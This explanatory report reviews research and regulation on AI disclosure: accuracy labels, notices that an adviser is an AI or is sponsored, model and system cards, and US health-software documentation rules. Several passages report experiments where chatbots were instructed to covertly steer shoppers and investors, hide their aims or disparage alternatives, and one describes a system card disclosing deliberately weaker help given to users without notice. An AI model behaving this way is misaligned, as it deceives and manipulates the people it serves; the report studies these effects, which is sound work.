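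Accuracy labels could become less informative if makers choose which test results to publish. In Erlei and colleagues' market, a bad system has a one-in-three chance of a high score on a single test. If its maker can run two tests and publish the better result, the chance of at least one high score rises to 5 in 9, assuming the results are independent. With three tests, it is 19 in 27, or about 70 percent. Good systems earn the label with a single test, so the extra labels all go to bad ones.

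| Tests the maker can choose from | Bad systems that earn the high label | Labelled system is good (3 bad in ten) | Labelled system is good (6 bad in ten) | Labelled system is good (9 bad in ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 88% | 67% | 25% |
| 2 | 56% | 81% | 55% | 17% |
| 3 | 70% | 77% | 49% | 14% |

The average participant gains from delegating only if the chosen system has at least a 53 percent chance of being good. When six in ten systems are bad, that chance is well above 53 percent if the label is based on one test, and barely above it if the label is based on the better of two. If developers can choose the best of three tests, the label is still true, but people who rely on it lose about one coin per decision. Systems that do well on one real benchmark tend to do well on others, so each extra test would weaken the label less than it does here, but developers also have far more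 than three benchmarks to choose from.

Makers of bad systems can also publish nothing, and buyers may not assume the worst about them. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. Higher grades raised people's trust, their intention to use the product and the price they thought it was worth. But people rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a middle grade, so a maker expecting a low grade would do better to stay unlabelled. This conflicts with economists' argument that makers of good products will disclose their quality and buyers will then assume the worst about the rest.

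An AI system without a label may lose users when a competitor has one. De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a certified AI system trusted uncertified ones less and were less inclined to use them. That would put pressure on makers of bad systems, but it would also hurt makers of good systems who had not yet applied for a certificate or could not afford one.

A law could deal with both problems by naming the test and requiring every maker to publish its result. In the example, this would return the market to the first row of the table and restore the low labels, which are the most reliable signal in the experiment because no good system carries one. But developers could then tune their systems to the named test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for this distortion by comparing models' estimated capabilities on benchmarks that developers optimise for with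 those on other benchmarks. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the optimised benchmarks, which the paper considers small. That average covers well-known models, whose scores many outsiders check, and it may not hold for a product like Workado's detector.

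## Notices that the adviser is an AI or is paid to recommend

Two other notices describe the adviser rather than its accuracy. An identity notice tells people they are dealing with an AI, and a payment notice tells them that someone pays the service to make its recommendations. Form CRS gives investors both kinds of information. In experiments, identity notices have sometimes led people to avoid a competent service, but people have mostly kept following paid advice after seeing a payment notice.

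### Sales calls from an undisclosed chatbot

*Machines vs. Humans* (2019), by Xueming Luo, Siliang Tong and two colleagues, reports a field experiment on chatbot disclosure. More than 6,200 customers of a financial services company were randomly assigned to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The calls offered loan renewals, according to *Selling in the Wild* (2026). The chatbot identified itself as a chatbot at the start of the call, later in the call or not at all, according to the publisher INFORMS's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*.

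When customers did not know that the caller was a chatbot, it made as many sales as proficient workers and four times as many as inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start of the call cut purchases by more than 79.7 percent. With equal numbers of customers, for every 100 sales the undisclosed chatbot made, inexperienced workers would make about 25 and the disclosed chatbot about 20.

Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and had much shorter calls. They thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a bias against machines, since the chatbot was objectively competent. Disclosure deterred fewer people when it came later or when the customer had used AI before. Many more people have used AI now than in 2019, so the same notice might reduce sales less.

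The chatbot sold well, however, and a good seller can also talk people into loans they don't need. Purchase rates can't show whether the customers who declined were worse off, but the result shows that many people turned down an offer they would have accepted from a caller they took to be human.

Return rates show better than sales whether a chatbot serves its customers. *Selling in the Wild* cites a 2025 study by Fang and colleagues in which a pre-purchase chatbot raised sales on a retail platform by 16.3 percent compared with no service. Return rates and ratings did not get worse, as they probably would have if the chatbot had pushed people into unsuitable purchases. A notice that kept shoppers from using such a service could leave them worse off.

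### When an AI label deters people

A more recent field experiment found a smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, tested a voice chatbot on 11,000 truck drivers who used a Chinese freight platform. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11 percent. The difference between the two results doesn't show that attitudes to chatbots have softened, because responding to a dispatcher is a much smaller commitment than renewing a loan.

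An AI label reduced purchases on a car-shopping platform in Asia, possibly for the opposite reason. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports an experiment that randomly assigned 152,634 users to seven groups of roughly 22,000. One group saw car pages with no summary of customer reviews. The other six saw a summary that gave either strengths and weaknesses or only strengths, and that was credited to an AI, a human editor or nobody.

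| Review summary | Label | Dealer appointments | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,741 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 1,752 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | Human editor | 1,709 | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | AI | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human editor | 1,905 | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 1,768 | 87 |

The AI label raised appointments by about a fifth and cut purchases nearly in half when the summary mentioned weaknesses. Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers expect an AI to have processed many reviews, so they take both the praise and the criticism more seriously. More of them would then visit the dealer because of the praise, but the criticism would stop some of them from buying. This would also explain why the label made almost no difference to purchases when the summary contained no criticism.

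Choi and colleagues also conclude that the label boosts purchases when the summary gives only strengths, but a difference of 87 purchases to 85 does not support this. Holtz, who commented on the paper at an FTC conference, thought its statistical inference and framing most needed improvement.

The paper warns regulators that a blanket labelling rule may hurt "platform economics". That would harm the platform, but not necessarily its customers. The cars cost about $62,000 on average, and a shopper who decides not to buy one because a summary calls it expensive to maintain and hard to park may have chosen well. The experiment did not measure which car, if any, suited each shopper.

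Other researchers have kept the content the same and changed only what people believed about its source, which shows more directly whether people reject equally good content. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes one such study, in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when the label credited an AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that people in another study preferred AI-written answers when they did not know the source, but that this preference fell once they did.

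Disclosure can also lower trust in whoever used the AI, as Schilke and Reimann found in 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 people. Participants saw the use of AI as less legitimate, and they lost trust whether or not they had already suspected that AI was used. The loss was smaller among people who viewed AI favourably.

*How to Disclose?* (2026) cites a workplace study by Tong and colleagues in which employees who were told that an AI had written their performance feedback trusted it less, learned less and did their jobs less well. Less trust does not always lead to a worse outcome, but in this case the notice seems to have discouraged employees from using feedback that would have helped them.

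### When an AI label makes no difference

Some experiments have found no loss of trust after disclosure. *How to Disclose?* also cites a study by Schanke and colleagues in which people trusted a voice agent more when it used a cloned voice, and still did after learning that AI was involved. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles that carried no AI notice, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Only the detailed notice lowered their trust and their willingness to subscribe, but even the one-line notice made them check sources more often. It is good for readers to check more without losing trust, though a study this small could easily have missed a slight drop in trust.

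An identity notice also has little effect on people who already know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults chat with a bot that argued for a government policy on behalf of a campaign. The conversation raised support for the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice, and by 13.1 points when a card before the chat and a banner during it identified the bot as AI. The experiment was large enough to rule out the notice having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

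Of the participants who saw the notice, 97.8 percent remembered it, but they didn't need it to know they were talking to an AI chatbot. At least 98 percent of those shown no notice also knew this when asked afterwards, and 29.5 percent of that group falsely remembered a label. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a preregistered study of 2,610 people, likewise found no detectable difference between a basic AI notice and no notice.

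The notice probably deterred Luo and colleagues' customers because they expected a person on the phone and didn't already know they were talking to an AI. Someone who opens a chatbot app already expects a chatbot. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act exempts systems that are obviously AI, so companies can mostly skip the notices that would change nothing but must still give the ones most likely to drive people away.

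### Sponsored books with and without a label

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) reported that a shopping assistant built on GPT-4 could push people toward a product without their noticing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether a label would protect people from this. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495. They secretly made a random fifth of the books shown "sponsored", so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

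Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time. Some chatbots listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally, while others were instructed to persuade people to choose it. One group read beforehand that the chatbot would promote certain products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them. Another group used a chatbot instructed to hide what it was doing.

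Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
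| Chatbot that persuades, no label | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The persuasive chatbot more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, raising it by 34 percentage points compared with the neutral one. Adding the label lowered the share by only 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, with separately recruited groups, which weakens the comparison.

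The persuasive chatbots often talked down the books that were not sponsored by adding caveats or describing them in only a flat sentence or two. People were more likely to choose the sponsored book in conversations where this happened more. A "Sponsored" label marks the book that the chatbot praises, but doesn't show that the chatbot has also made the other four sound dull. When the label was on, the chatbots argued in much the same way, and some presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

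The choices were steered, but they were not clearly worse. The sponsored books were a random selection from those that matched the reader's request, so on average they should have suited her as well as the others. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no reliable difference between groups. (Most people would evidently rather have a dollar than a book with an average price of $7.40, so they may not have chosen very carefully.)

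The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the exchange again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot, including among people who had seen the labels all along. Those people apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

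*Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also found that people miss ads even when they are labelled. The study gave 179 people everyday tasks to do with a chatbot that had no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (AIhub, 2026), by the same researchers, gives the example of a chatbot that recommends a particular calorie-tracking app when asked for a diet and exercise plan. Even with the label, 49 percent of participants noticed no ads.

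People rated the chatbot with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the one without ads. When the ads were labelled, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. A company that labels its ads may therefore lose goodwill to one that doesn't, much as the mortgage statement drove people from brokers to direct lenders.

### A bank's chatbot and the worse fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice in which one option was always worse, whereas a sponsored novel may be as good as any other. Investors decided how much of a 100-unit income to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then picked one of two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value, and Fund B charged 6 units and 3 percent.

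Which fund is better depends only on the amount invested. An investor who pays in 45 units has 43 left after A's purchase charge, and the 9 percent fee reduces that to the equivalent of 39.1. With B, she has 39 left after the purchase charge and the equivalent of 37.8 after the fee. Growth in the index multiplies both figures equally, so A is better for her whatever the market does. For an investor who pays in 100 units, B is better, with 91.2 against 89.2. The two funds give the same result at about 67 units.

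The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, identified the better fund 99 percent of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally. In the experiment, they instructed it to promote a fund chosen at random. They described it to some investors only as an AI adviser. They told others that it came from their bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. Human advisers worked for a similar disclosed bonus.

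| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without any advice, 63.7 percent of investors chose the better fund. The bank's chatbot raised that share by 26 percentage points or lowered it by 28, depending on its instructions, and the disclosure did not measurably protect the investors the chatbot misled. Knowledge did not protect them either, since among investors who paid in at least 67 units, 87.7 percent chose the better fund without advice, but only 47.9 percent did when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

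The test can't isolate the effect of disclosing the bank's interest, because the bank's name was disclosed at the same time. Some people may have trusted the chatbot more because it came from a bank, which could have offset any suspicion about the bonus. The estimate is also consistent with a protective effect of several points. Participants also had little money at stake, since choosing the worse fund cost them less than 10 pence at the index's average growth. A similar gap in fees would add up to a great deal over thirty years of real saving.

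The disclosure was also vague, telling investors that their choice affected someone's bonus but not which fund earned it. Since the chatbot was equally likely to promote either fund, an investor who always rejected its advice would have been wrong half the time. Firms that wrote in Form CRS that they "may" have a conflict gave their clients the same problem.

### Disclosing what the chatbot has instructions to do

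Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tried a more specific notice on a third group. These participants saw the AI label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to hide its goal. The chatbot moved their views by 6.3 points, about half as far as in the other groups. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative than the other groups did, but they talked for at least as long.

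This notice probably worked better because readers could use it during the conversation. Investors in Greubel and colleagues' study knew that someone had an interest, and shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' study knew which books the chatbot would favour. But participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study knew what the chatbot would argue and how, so they could recognise the tactic when the chatbot used it. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, and nobody seems to have tested a notice that discloses a chatbot's instructions on people choosing products.

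Even the detailed notice left half of the effect in place. It could also make people resist good arguments, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not check because they had no measure of which policies deserved support. They point out that such a notice relies on the company to describe its own instructions truthfully, and they recommend making it binding and open to audit.

More detailed disclosure does not always help. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, the study of 2,610 people, also tested labels disclosing that the assistant was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. These labels slightly lowered people's trust and their interest in using the assistant again, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

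A notice could instead suggest an action. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose instructions hinted that one airline was a sponsor. Ten openly available models recommended the sponsor's flight 46.9 percent of the time, although it cost about twice as much as the alternative. When the user's message first asked for a neutral comparison table, the figure fell to 1.0 percent. "Ask for a comparison table" would fit on a label, but the experiment used scripted messages, so it doesn't show how many people would follow the suggestion. Companies could also instruct their models to slant the table.

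### How current assistants mark advertising

ChatGPT now carries ads on its free and low-cost tiers, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines their audience. In June 2026 OpenAI changed the label on these ads from "Sponsored" to "Ad", according to *ChatGPT Ads To Compete With Google Maps* (MediaPost, 2026). *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also begun testing ads that appear while ChatGPT works on an answer. Google shows ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers in its search engine (Southern, *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*, 2026).

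*OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI now accepts some ads for health and financial products and that it changed its advertising rules four times between March and August 2026.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's approach as adding a matched ad while leaving the answer unchanged. If so, these ads resemble the neutral chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, which hardly affected choices, more than the persuasive one. Keeping the seller's instructions out of the answer may protect users more than any label could. Salvi and colleagues list it among the structural measures regulators should consider.

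Labels can also affect where ads appear. Ai and colleagues asked people to compare versions of the same answer with the same ad in different places, and collected more than 18,000 judgments. When the ad had a "Sponsored" label, people preferred it nearer the end of the answer than when it had no label. They also tended to dislike the positions where ads were easiest to notice. A company that places ads where users prefer them could therefore respond to a labelling rule by moving ads to places where fewer people notice the label.

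A notice that an adviser is paid to recommend products does not disclose steering that nobody pays for. In a randomised shopping experiment described by ProMarket, people who used ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini, which had no sponsor to disclose, spent more than people who searched online, and the products they bought had no better ratings. People whose chatbot was instructed to favour more expensive products spent the most.

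### Why the two notices work so differently

A listener who hears an identity notice at the start of a call only has to decide whether to stay or hang up. This takes no calculation, and any dislike of machines is enough to make her hang up. The notice may deter her even when the service is good, because it contains no information about quality.

A payment notice requires more of users than a notice that the adviser is an AI. They have already chosen the assistant and want its help, and they have to estimate how much the sponsor has biased each recommendation while reading fluent arguments for the sponsored product. Clients in Cain's experiments had the same difficulty with human advisers and discounted the advice too little, even when they knew about the conflict of interest.

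The case for either notice is weak if the only aim is to help people choose better. Few of these experiments measured whether people's choices suited them. Where the better choice was known, as with the index funds, the disclosure did not help.

### The case for requiring both anyway

People may have a right to know who is advising them, and on whose behalf, even if knowing doesn't help them choose better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr draw on philosophical work about manipulation to argue that covert influence is wrong because its purpose is hidden. A customer who thinks she is getting impartial advice has agreed to something different from what she receives, even if the sponsored book turns out to be good.

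The same reasoning applies to disclosing that the adviser is an AI. Luo and colleagues' chatbot made most of its sales to people who would have refused if they had known it was a chatbot. They would have been entitled to refuse even if they misjudged its competence. A person can want a human caller for reasons unrelated to sales skill. She may not want to discuss her debts with software, or may want someone who can be held responsible for what was promised.

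Disclosing that an adviser is an AI can harm people who are prejudiced against AI, as with the employees who learned less from feedback once they knew its source. But a company that conceals the source to prevent this harm is deciding for people which of their preferences count, and it usually profits from doing so. It can disclose the source and still reduce the harm by showing people evidence that the feedback is good or by offering a human alternative.

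The argument from autonomy also favors early disclosure. Late disclosure saved sales in Luo and colleagues' experiment, but a notice cannot inform a decision that someone has already made. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes that AI systems identify themselves whenever a user asks, so that people can check at any point in a conversation. This is a useful fallback, especially for lifelike voices, but someone who never suspects a machine will not think to ask.

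Lawmakers who justify notices by autonomy don't need to show that choices improve, but they still need to test whether people know the disclosed fact when they decide. The identity notice in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment met that standard, since nearly everyone remembered it. Tang and colleagues' ad label did not, because half of the people shown it noticed no advertising. Salvi and colleagues' result is harder to interpret, as some shoppers may have seen the "Sponsored" labels without thinking of sponsorship as bias. A regulator could find out whether a notice meets the standard by asking users, just before they choose, which recommendations someone has paid for.

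## Model cards, system cards and labels for medical AI

An accuracy label or a "Sponsored" tag fits on a screen, but developers use separate documents, some hundreds of pages long, to explain more fully how they tested a model and where it fails. Ordinary users probably seldom open these documents, so the case for requiring them depends largely on whether someone else, such as a hospital's purchasing committee, reads and acts on them.

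### From model card to system card

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) to help developers, policymakers and prospective users compare models on fairness as well as on the usual measures of performance. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the proposed card's nine sections. They cover the model's version, licence, contact details, training data and intended uses, how the developer measured performance and on what data, the results for different groups of people, and the known risks.

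Separate results for each group can change a buyer's mind. Suppose a smile detector is right on 76 of 80 test photographs of younger adults and 14 of 20 of older adults, or 90 of 100 overall. A company that wants to use it in retirement homes should expect about 70 percent accuracy, which it could not have learned from the overall figure.

A short card can cover a smile detector, which does only one task. A leading language model has thousands of uses, and its developer usually publishes a system card describing the model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. The June card for their predecessors had 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. By comparison,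 most firms must keep Form CRS to two pages.

The September card's summary explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, will not perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity that could also help someone cause harm. A paragraph on the product page for the next version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes the same limit. It explains that the safeguards automatically send many flagged questions on these subjects to less capable models, and that teams with legitimate work can apply for adjusted safeguards. It does not state how often the safeguards flag harmless questions, which a biology student would want to know before paying for a subscription.

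A user who reads neither document may still learn of the limit when she runs into it. The June card described the biology and cybersecurity safeguards as visible to users, according to a passage that readers quoted in a Hacker News discussion, *System Card*. A notice at that point concerns a single answer, so she can decide to look elsewhere for a better one, but it comes too late to help her choose a product.

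### What developers leave out

Smaller developers often document much less. Many share their models on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download them. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) checked about 98,000 models there for the entries in an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a system.

| Entry | Share of models that have it |
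|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Training datasets | 39% |
| Training settings | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risks | 10% |

The measurement found no entries for intended use or ethical considerations. The extraction software probably missed them, since other audits do find such sections, and it may also have missed some statements of limitations.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards from the same site. More than 90 covered the model's architecture, computing needs and performance measures. About 60 named unsuitable uses, and about 20 covered how to interpret the model's workings. *Learning From the Best* (2026) sampled 18 cards for popular models and found that 12 had content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Those 18 may be better than most, because their median length was about 1,040 words, more than twice the median for popular models generally.

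*What's documented in AI?* (2024), an earlier audit of 32,000 model cards, found that developers filled in the training section most consistently. The limitations and evaluation sections were among those they most often left empty. Developers are therefore more likely to document what another programmer needs to run a model than what a buyer needs to decide whether to use it.

The large companies write more, but they also leave gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores major developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the 2025 edition changed some questions and added companies, so the averages are not fully comparable. Companies tend to publish test results for abilities and risks but disclose less about how they ran the tests, whether outsiders took part, and whether the test questions were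 in the training data. Without knowing what was in the training data, a reader cannot tell whether a model solved the problems or had been trained on the answers.

### Studies of readers

No published randomised study appears to have tested whether model documentation leads people to choose a more suitable AI product. *What's documented in AI?* provides the nearest evidence on real choices. The study added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate rise in downloads. This suggests that the cards changed people's choices, but nobody checked whether the models suited the people who downloaded them. A card that honestly lists serious faults ought to put some readers off, so more downloads aren't always a sign of success.

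Shorter formats, often called nutrition labels, are meant for people who won't read a full card. Sendak and colleagues designed a "model facts" label to help frontline clinicians decide when to rely on a medical AI tool. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* points out that patients had nothing similar.

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* tested patient-facing labels for an AI heart care device in two survey experiments. Most participants found the labels easy to read and understand. Their trust in the device and willingness to have it used in their care rose most with information that a health professional would oversee it, that a regulator had approved it, that it performed well, and that it added something to existing care. Participants gave less weight to external validation, meaning tests on patients from outside the group used to build the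 device.

External validation, like the data-quality score in Erlei and colleagues' market, is one of the better clues to whether a device will work as well in a new hospital as it did in the developer's tests. A patient who overlooks it may trust a device because of a result that doesn't apply to her hospital. The experiments cannot show how often this would happen, because participants rated their own understanding and there was no preset benchmark for which device was the better choice.

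Clinicians also want better documents. The European interview study *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* calls for a compulsory standard document, like the leaflet in a box of medicine, and notes that model cards are not yet widely used. It warns that clinicians without clear documentation may refuse to use AI for fear of legal liability, which is underreliance if the tool is good.

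Doctors can apply some limits without statistical training. *SMART*, a proposed card for clinical AI, includes an example for a tool that predicts whether chronic obstructive pulmonary disease will flare up within 12 months. The card restricts the tool to hospital outpatients aged 40 or older with a confirmed diagnosis. A doctor can see at once that the tool is not meant for a 35-year-old patient.

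### Source attributes in US health records

The United States went furthest in requiring such information where clinicians work. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's 2024 rule, HTI-1, required certified software to include documentation for the predictive tools its developer supplied, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

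The rule took effect in January 2025 and listed 31 "source attributes" that users had to be able to look up. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises these as who built and paid for the tool, what it was for, which patients it covered, its known risks, the data behind it, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

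The descriptions had to be in plain language, but according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers could put them behind a link instead of on the screen where the alert appeared. A nurse who received a sepsis alert might therefore have had to leave the patient's record to learn how often the alert was wrong.

ONC had expected hospitals with this information to pick more accurate tools, and estimated that better sepsis detection alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. In December 2025 it proposed to withdraw the requirement because it saw no sign of those benefits. ONC wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It had also found no evidence that the rule had led anyone to remove a poor tool or test one on local patients.

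Some people may have used the information despite the lack of public evidence that they did. The attributes had been available for less than a year, and nobody seems to have studied their use. ONC relied instead on reports from software developers that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to read the attributes. Those developers had to bear the cost of the rule, but they were also well placed to count how often users opened the attributes, and ONC could have asked them for the figures.

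### The dispute over withdrawing the rule

ONC had other reasons besides low use. Developers had complained that the work was costly and held back innovation, and a presidential order had told agencies to revise rules that might slow American AI. The rule also covered the makers of certified record software but not other companies that sold similar tools. As with the mortgage brokers' statement, a frank list of faults could have led a hospital to choose an undocumented rival over a certified tool. ONC lacked the legal authority to extend the rule to those other companies.

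The California Department of Justice (2026) urged ONC to keep the requirement. In an inquiry that began in 2022, many California hospitals had told the department that they relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were fair. The hospitals generally could not see how vendors had built the tools, because the vendors treated the details as trade secrets.

The department also described a tool that hospitals and insurers nationwide used to pick patients for extra care. Researchers reported in 2019 that it underestimated the needs of Black patients. It used past healthcare costs as a proxy for medical need, and Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care. A hospital that read what the tool predicted might have asked whether cost was a sensible substitute for need. The source attributes included a description of a tool's output, but a vague entry such as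 "risk score" would not have prompted that question.

As evidence of demand for the cards, the department cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90 percent of more than 150 responding members rated transparency as important. The coalition had also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. These facts show that professionals want the information, but not that they chose better tools with it. The department argued that if clinicians found the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them.

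ONC released its final rule on October 26, 2026. The requirements for source attributes and risk management remain in force until December 28, 2026. A large majority of the commenters on this part of the rule had opposed ending them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that the attributes were mainly for the hospital teams that buy tools and oversee their safety, so ONC was wrong to focus on clinicians. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but concluded that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. It left the safety of algorithms to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and to a federal rule against discrimination.

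Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the government estimates the final rule will save $1.55 billion. That estimate covers the removal of 14 certification criteria and changes to seven others, so it is much higher than the cost of the model cards alone. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of electronic health record software, welcomed the rule and noted that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

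ONC had also planned to drop its privacy and security criteria but kept them after providers objected. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) reports that providers did not want the burden of checking those features themselves. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to demand such features in a contract. Gayed, who supports the rule, defends treating AI documentation differently, arguing that buyers cannot easily verify security, whereas developers can decide how to explain their own AI. The California inquiry weakens that distinction, since hospitals there could not easily verify how vendors had built their AI tools either.

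Hospitals can still require the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A large hospital system may succeed, but a rural clinic may have to accept whatever the vendor provides.

### The FDA's advice on labelling

The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device, and it had authorised 950 AI devices by August 2024. In draft guidance from January 2025, it advised developers to state on the label that a device uses AI, and to explain what information goes in, what result comes out and how the clinician should use it. The label should also describe the data behind the model, its performance (including differences between groups of patients) and its known limitations. The FDA suggested a model card as one way to present these facts and included an example in the draft.

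FDA guidance of this kind does not bind developers, but the agency examines a device's proposed labelling before authorising it, so it can ask the developer to add a missing limitation before the product reaches a hospital. To certify software, ONC checked whether it could supply the source attributes, but did not judge whether each tool was safe and effective. The FDA does not review many of the predictive tools in health record software, so its guidance will not replace the source attributes for them.

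### Documents that reach users through other people

If a hospital reads the documentation for a sepsis alert system and rejects the system as inaccurate, patients benefit even if they never read the documentation themselves. Journalists could use the same document to find a story, and regulators could use it to find a false claim, as when the FTC compared Workado's advertised accuracy with independent test results.

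Outsiders can get a product changed, as happened with a sepsis alert made by Epic, a large maker of medical record software. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested the alert on patients at a Michigan hospital and found that it missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases. Journalists covered the problem, and Epic overhauled the alert in 2022, before HTI-1 existed. The researchers succeeded because they had patient records on which to test the alert. A model card would not have given them those records, but other hospitals might have learned from one sooner that they needed to run their own tests.

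The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published on June 9, disclosed that the model would give less effective help with building advanced language models. The passage quoted on Hacker News added that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". A programmer could therefore have received deliberately weaker help without knowing it. Two days later Anthropic changed the safeguard to switch such requests to one of its Opus models, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. The timing suggests that criticism from readers had some influence, though it does not prove it. Without the card, outsiders would have struggled to discover the safeguard.

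Other faults appear only when someone checks a system in use, so a vendor's description written before launch cannot include them. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare trial in six states in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests. Clinicians then reviewed the cases and approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not, which raised the approval rate to 84 percent. The public knows this because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain them.

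These cases are evidence that intermediaries can help, but they don't establish how often. Successes are easier to find than failures because a document that nobody acts on does not make the news.

Intermediaries also need a different kind of document than patients do. A hospital's safety team may want the full test method and a record of every change to the model, but that much detail would make a patient's label unreadable. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) proposed that regulators keep the source attributes but require them in a machine-readable form, with a version history. Hospitals, insurers and accreditation bodies could then check them continuously. This would help catch gradual declines in a model's performance as the mix of patients changes, if developers had to report new results as well as new wording.

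Writers can also summarize a long document for a wider audience. The post on Don't Worry About the Vase condenses the Fable 5.1 card into about 4,500 words but assumes some familiarity with system cards. Such a summary depends on a writer taking an interest, which is less likely for a little-known hospital tool than for a famous chatbot.

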